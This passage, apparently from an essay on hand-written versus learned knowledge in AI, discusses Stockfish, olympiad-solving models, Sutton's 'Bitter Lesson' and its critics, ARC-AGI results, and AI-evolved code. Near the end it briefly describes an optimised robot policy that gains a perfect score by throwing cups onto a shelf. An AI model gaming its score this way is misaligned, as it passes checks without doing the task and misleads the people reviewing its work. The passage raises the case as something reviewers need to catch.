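The hand-written knowledge in the 2017 version of Stockfish can be divided into scoring and search. The program scored each position using features that chess experts had designed, such as the value of the pieces, pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. A separate alpha-beta search looked ahead, skipping lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. Silver and colleagues noted that neural networks had until then been too slow to compete with hand-written scoring in this kind of search.

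In 2020, the developers of the chess engine Stockfish added a small neural network that updates its calculation after each move instead of starting again. The new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor. At first, the network learned from positions that the old Stockfish had scored using its hand-written evaluation. Later versions also learned from the games of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. In 2024, the developers released the first version without any hand-written evaluation.

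The search is still code, and parts of it rely on knowledge of chess. One shortcut assumes that making a move is always at least as good as passing. If a position looks winning even after a pass, the search does not examine it further. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse, so the code switches the shortcut off where zugzwang is likely. The developers keep the shortcut because the time it saves outweighs the few mistakes it still causes. They test each proposed change to such rules in thousands of games instead of relying on their own judgement, and keep it only if the results support it.

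With a learned evaluation and a hand-written search, Stockfish went on to beat Leela Chess Zero in most of the main computer championships. In this case, removing hand-written knowledge helped in evaluating positions, where experts could only approximate the right answer. The hand-written code stayed in the search, much of which relies on exact logic.

### Olympiad gold without formal tools

Mathematics provides a similar test. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 relied on formal languages and symbolic checking for their silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker.

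Formal tools were still useful. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved the same number of problems that year with proofs in Lean. But the two general models showed that a network could find olympiad proofs without a symbolic module guiding or correcting it as it worked.

The olympiad's own graders still had to mark Gemini's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Marking by hand is practical for a few pages on six problems, but not for much longer proofs. Models may stop needing a proof checker such as Lean to find proofs, but the longer those proofs are, the more people will need one to verify them.

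### "The Bitter Lesson" and two replies

The best-known argument against built-in knowledge is by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws it from the history of AI, in four steps:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
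4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, early systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. The underlying cause is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade, while a team of experts can write rules only about as fast as before. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge and greater computation could in principle be combined, but argues that time spent on one is usually time taken from the other.

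More computation and data move a system down the table of junction delays. In terms of bias and variance, the advantage of a rule shrinks, while any error in it remains. Game-playing systems move down the table unusually fast, because a program can generate millions of correctly scored games by playing against itself. Human games of Go fit all four steps, as does hand-written evaluation in chess, which led for decades and then lost to learned evaluation.

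Built-in knowledge can hold a system back by biasing it, but the exact rules of Go add no such bias because they are correct. Self-play also needs a way to score the games, so the unlimited data in Sutton's strongest cases depended on a small amount of hand-written code that was completely correct. No such code exists for hospitals or roads, where each example takes time to collect or carries a risk.

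The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but it moves to designing the network, including convolution, and to choosing and labelling the training data. In his example, a network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to recognise a colour under changing light. Brooks thinks that collecting enough labelled images to teach it this would build in knowledge just as much as coding it by hand.

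The cases support part of this, since concept supervision puts people's knowledge into a system through labels. But AlphaZero's developers did not replace the knowledge of Go experts with an equal amount of their own. They used nearly the same settings for three different games, so their ingenuity was general and others could reuse it. The later success of vision transformers also suggests that convolution was less essential than Brooks thought.

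Brooks's other main point, that a comparison should count the total cost, has held up better. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games. A company that trains one model for a billion users can spread such a cost across them, but a laboratory with one robot cannot. Total cost also matters in the Tufts comparison, where the hybrid took much less energy to train, though on a task that suited it.

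*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) argues that AlphaGo and its successors were never blank slates, because their developers built in tree search, convolution, the rules of the game and, at times, its symmetries. Of these, DeepMind's earlier Atari program had only convolution, and Marcus inferred that the extra structure explained much of the later programs' strength. MuZero, published the following year, tested this inference by removing the rules from inside the search. It showed that they were unnecessary there, but it still relied on search, and AlphaGo Zero's lower rating without search suggests how much search contributed.

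Sutton would not count this as an objection, because search is one of the two general methods that *The Bitter Lesson* recommends. Marcus counts the same tree search as a classical symbolic technique and calls the programs hybrids. They agree about what the programs contain but disagree about whether a general-purpose algorithm is "human knowledge", and no experiment can settle that. A more useful distinction is between knowledge of how to solve problems, which these programs kept, and opinions about what a good position looks like, which they dropped.

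Marcus's second argument is that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games, while common sense is open-ended. In 2020, he cited GPT-2, an early language model, as evidence. Given a passage in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the new total as seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems would keep making such mistakes unless they reasoned over detailed internal models of the world.

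Current language models answer questions like this easily, and they learned to do so mostly from more data and computation. This is strong evidence against the idea that people would have to supply the knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence against the need for internal models, since networks may form their own. McCoy and colleagues found structured representations in language models, which is some evidence that networks do this. Marcus now places more emphasis on efficiency and on choosing different tools for different jobs, and the Tufts result supports this for one narrow task.

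### Learning a new rule from a few examples

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks have the same rule. ARC-AGI-2 therefore belongs in the top row of the junction table, where data are scarcest and prior assumptions matter most.

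Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested how well a program could do without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It repeatedly alters its best candidates, guided by hand-written pattern detectors that cover the basic ideas the tasks rely on, such as movement and counting. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a reported cost of $0.000035 per task.

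Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC had won with about 24%, but possibly on different hidden tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, the higher score suggests that the two systems solve partly different tasks, so a symbolic solver that needs very little compute is worth adding when compute is limited.

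Without such a limit, learned knowledge is far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A large model also brings strong assumptions to each task, but it learned them in training, so nobody had to list them. This result supports Sutton's argument in a setting that critics had long considered a weak point of neural networks.

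ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. When it launched in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the conventional software around a model, which can control what the model sees and what it keeps from earlier steps. Changing this software raised the score by nearly 30 points, so it still matters a great deal. However, the setup was adapted to OpenAI's models rather than to the games, so the gain is not evidence that anyone had to write down knowledge about the games.

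### When AI writes the modules

Much of the case against hand-written knowledge is that it takes people too long to write, and models that write code have sharply reduced that time. An engineer can describe a rule, a data converter or a simple planner in a paragraph and have working code within minutes. This makes it practical to write a module for a single job and throw it away if a learned version does better.

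Models can go further and improve the code themselves. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One program it found helps schedule work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred this short program to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict what it would do.

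RHO, from June 2026, evolves robot policies written as code. A policy determines what the robot does in each situation. If it is a program, an engineer can read the condition for closing the gripper, change it and rerun the program, which is impossible with a policy stored in millions of weights.

Evolved code does not fit neatly on either side of the older argument. It is symbolic, as Marcus would like, but search and learning produced it. Sutton objected to building in what people have already discovered, not to programs themselves. Evolved code can also contain a rule that no expert believed in, if the code scores well.

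When code is easy to generate, the work shifts from writing to review. An expert who writes a rule by hand knows why it is there, but perhaps nobody knows why a generated rule is there until a reviewer works it out. A generated module is "human-specified" only to the extent that people have checked what it is supposed to do.

The most important thing to review is the test that selects the code. If a robot policy is scored by how many cups end up on a shelf, an easy-to-read program that throws them there may get a perfect score. The reviewer has to work out what the score leaves out, which is the same problem as finding a missing condition in a specification.

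Choosing the best of many programs also makes the winner look better than it is. If 1,000 candidate policies all succeed 80% of the time and each gets 50 trials, the top scorer will probably succeed in at least 48 by luck alone, an apparent rate of at least 96%. Measuring its true rate requires new trials that played no part in the selection.

Reviewers must then check the interfaces. A generated rule might close the gripper when the distance is below 5, assuming centimetres, when the camera module reports metres. The rule would succeed in every run in a simulator that uses centimetres, but the real gripper would close while the cup was still several metres away. Reviewers must also look for the hand-set thresholds and stacked corrections that Sculley and colleagues described, because optimising a score does not prevent them. If a threshold works only with the current version of the camera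 network, the code should record that, so whoever retrains the network knows to retest the policy.
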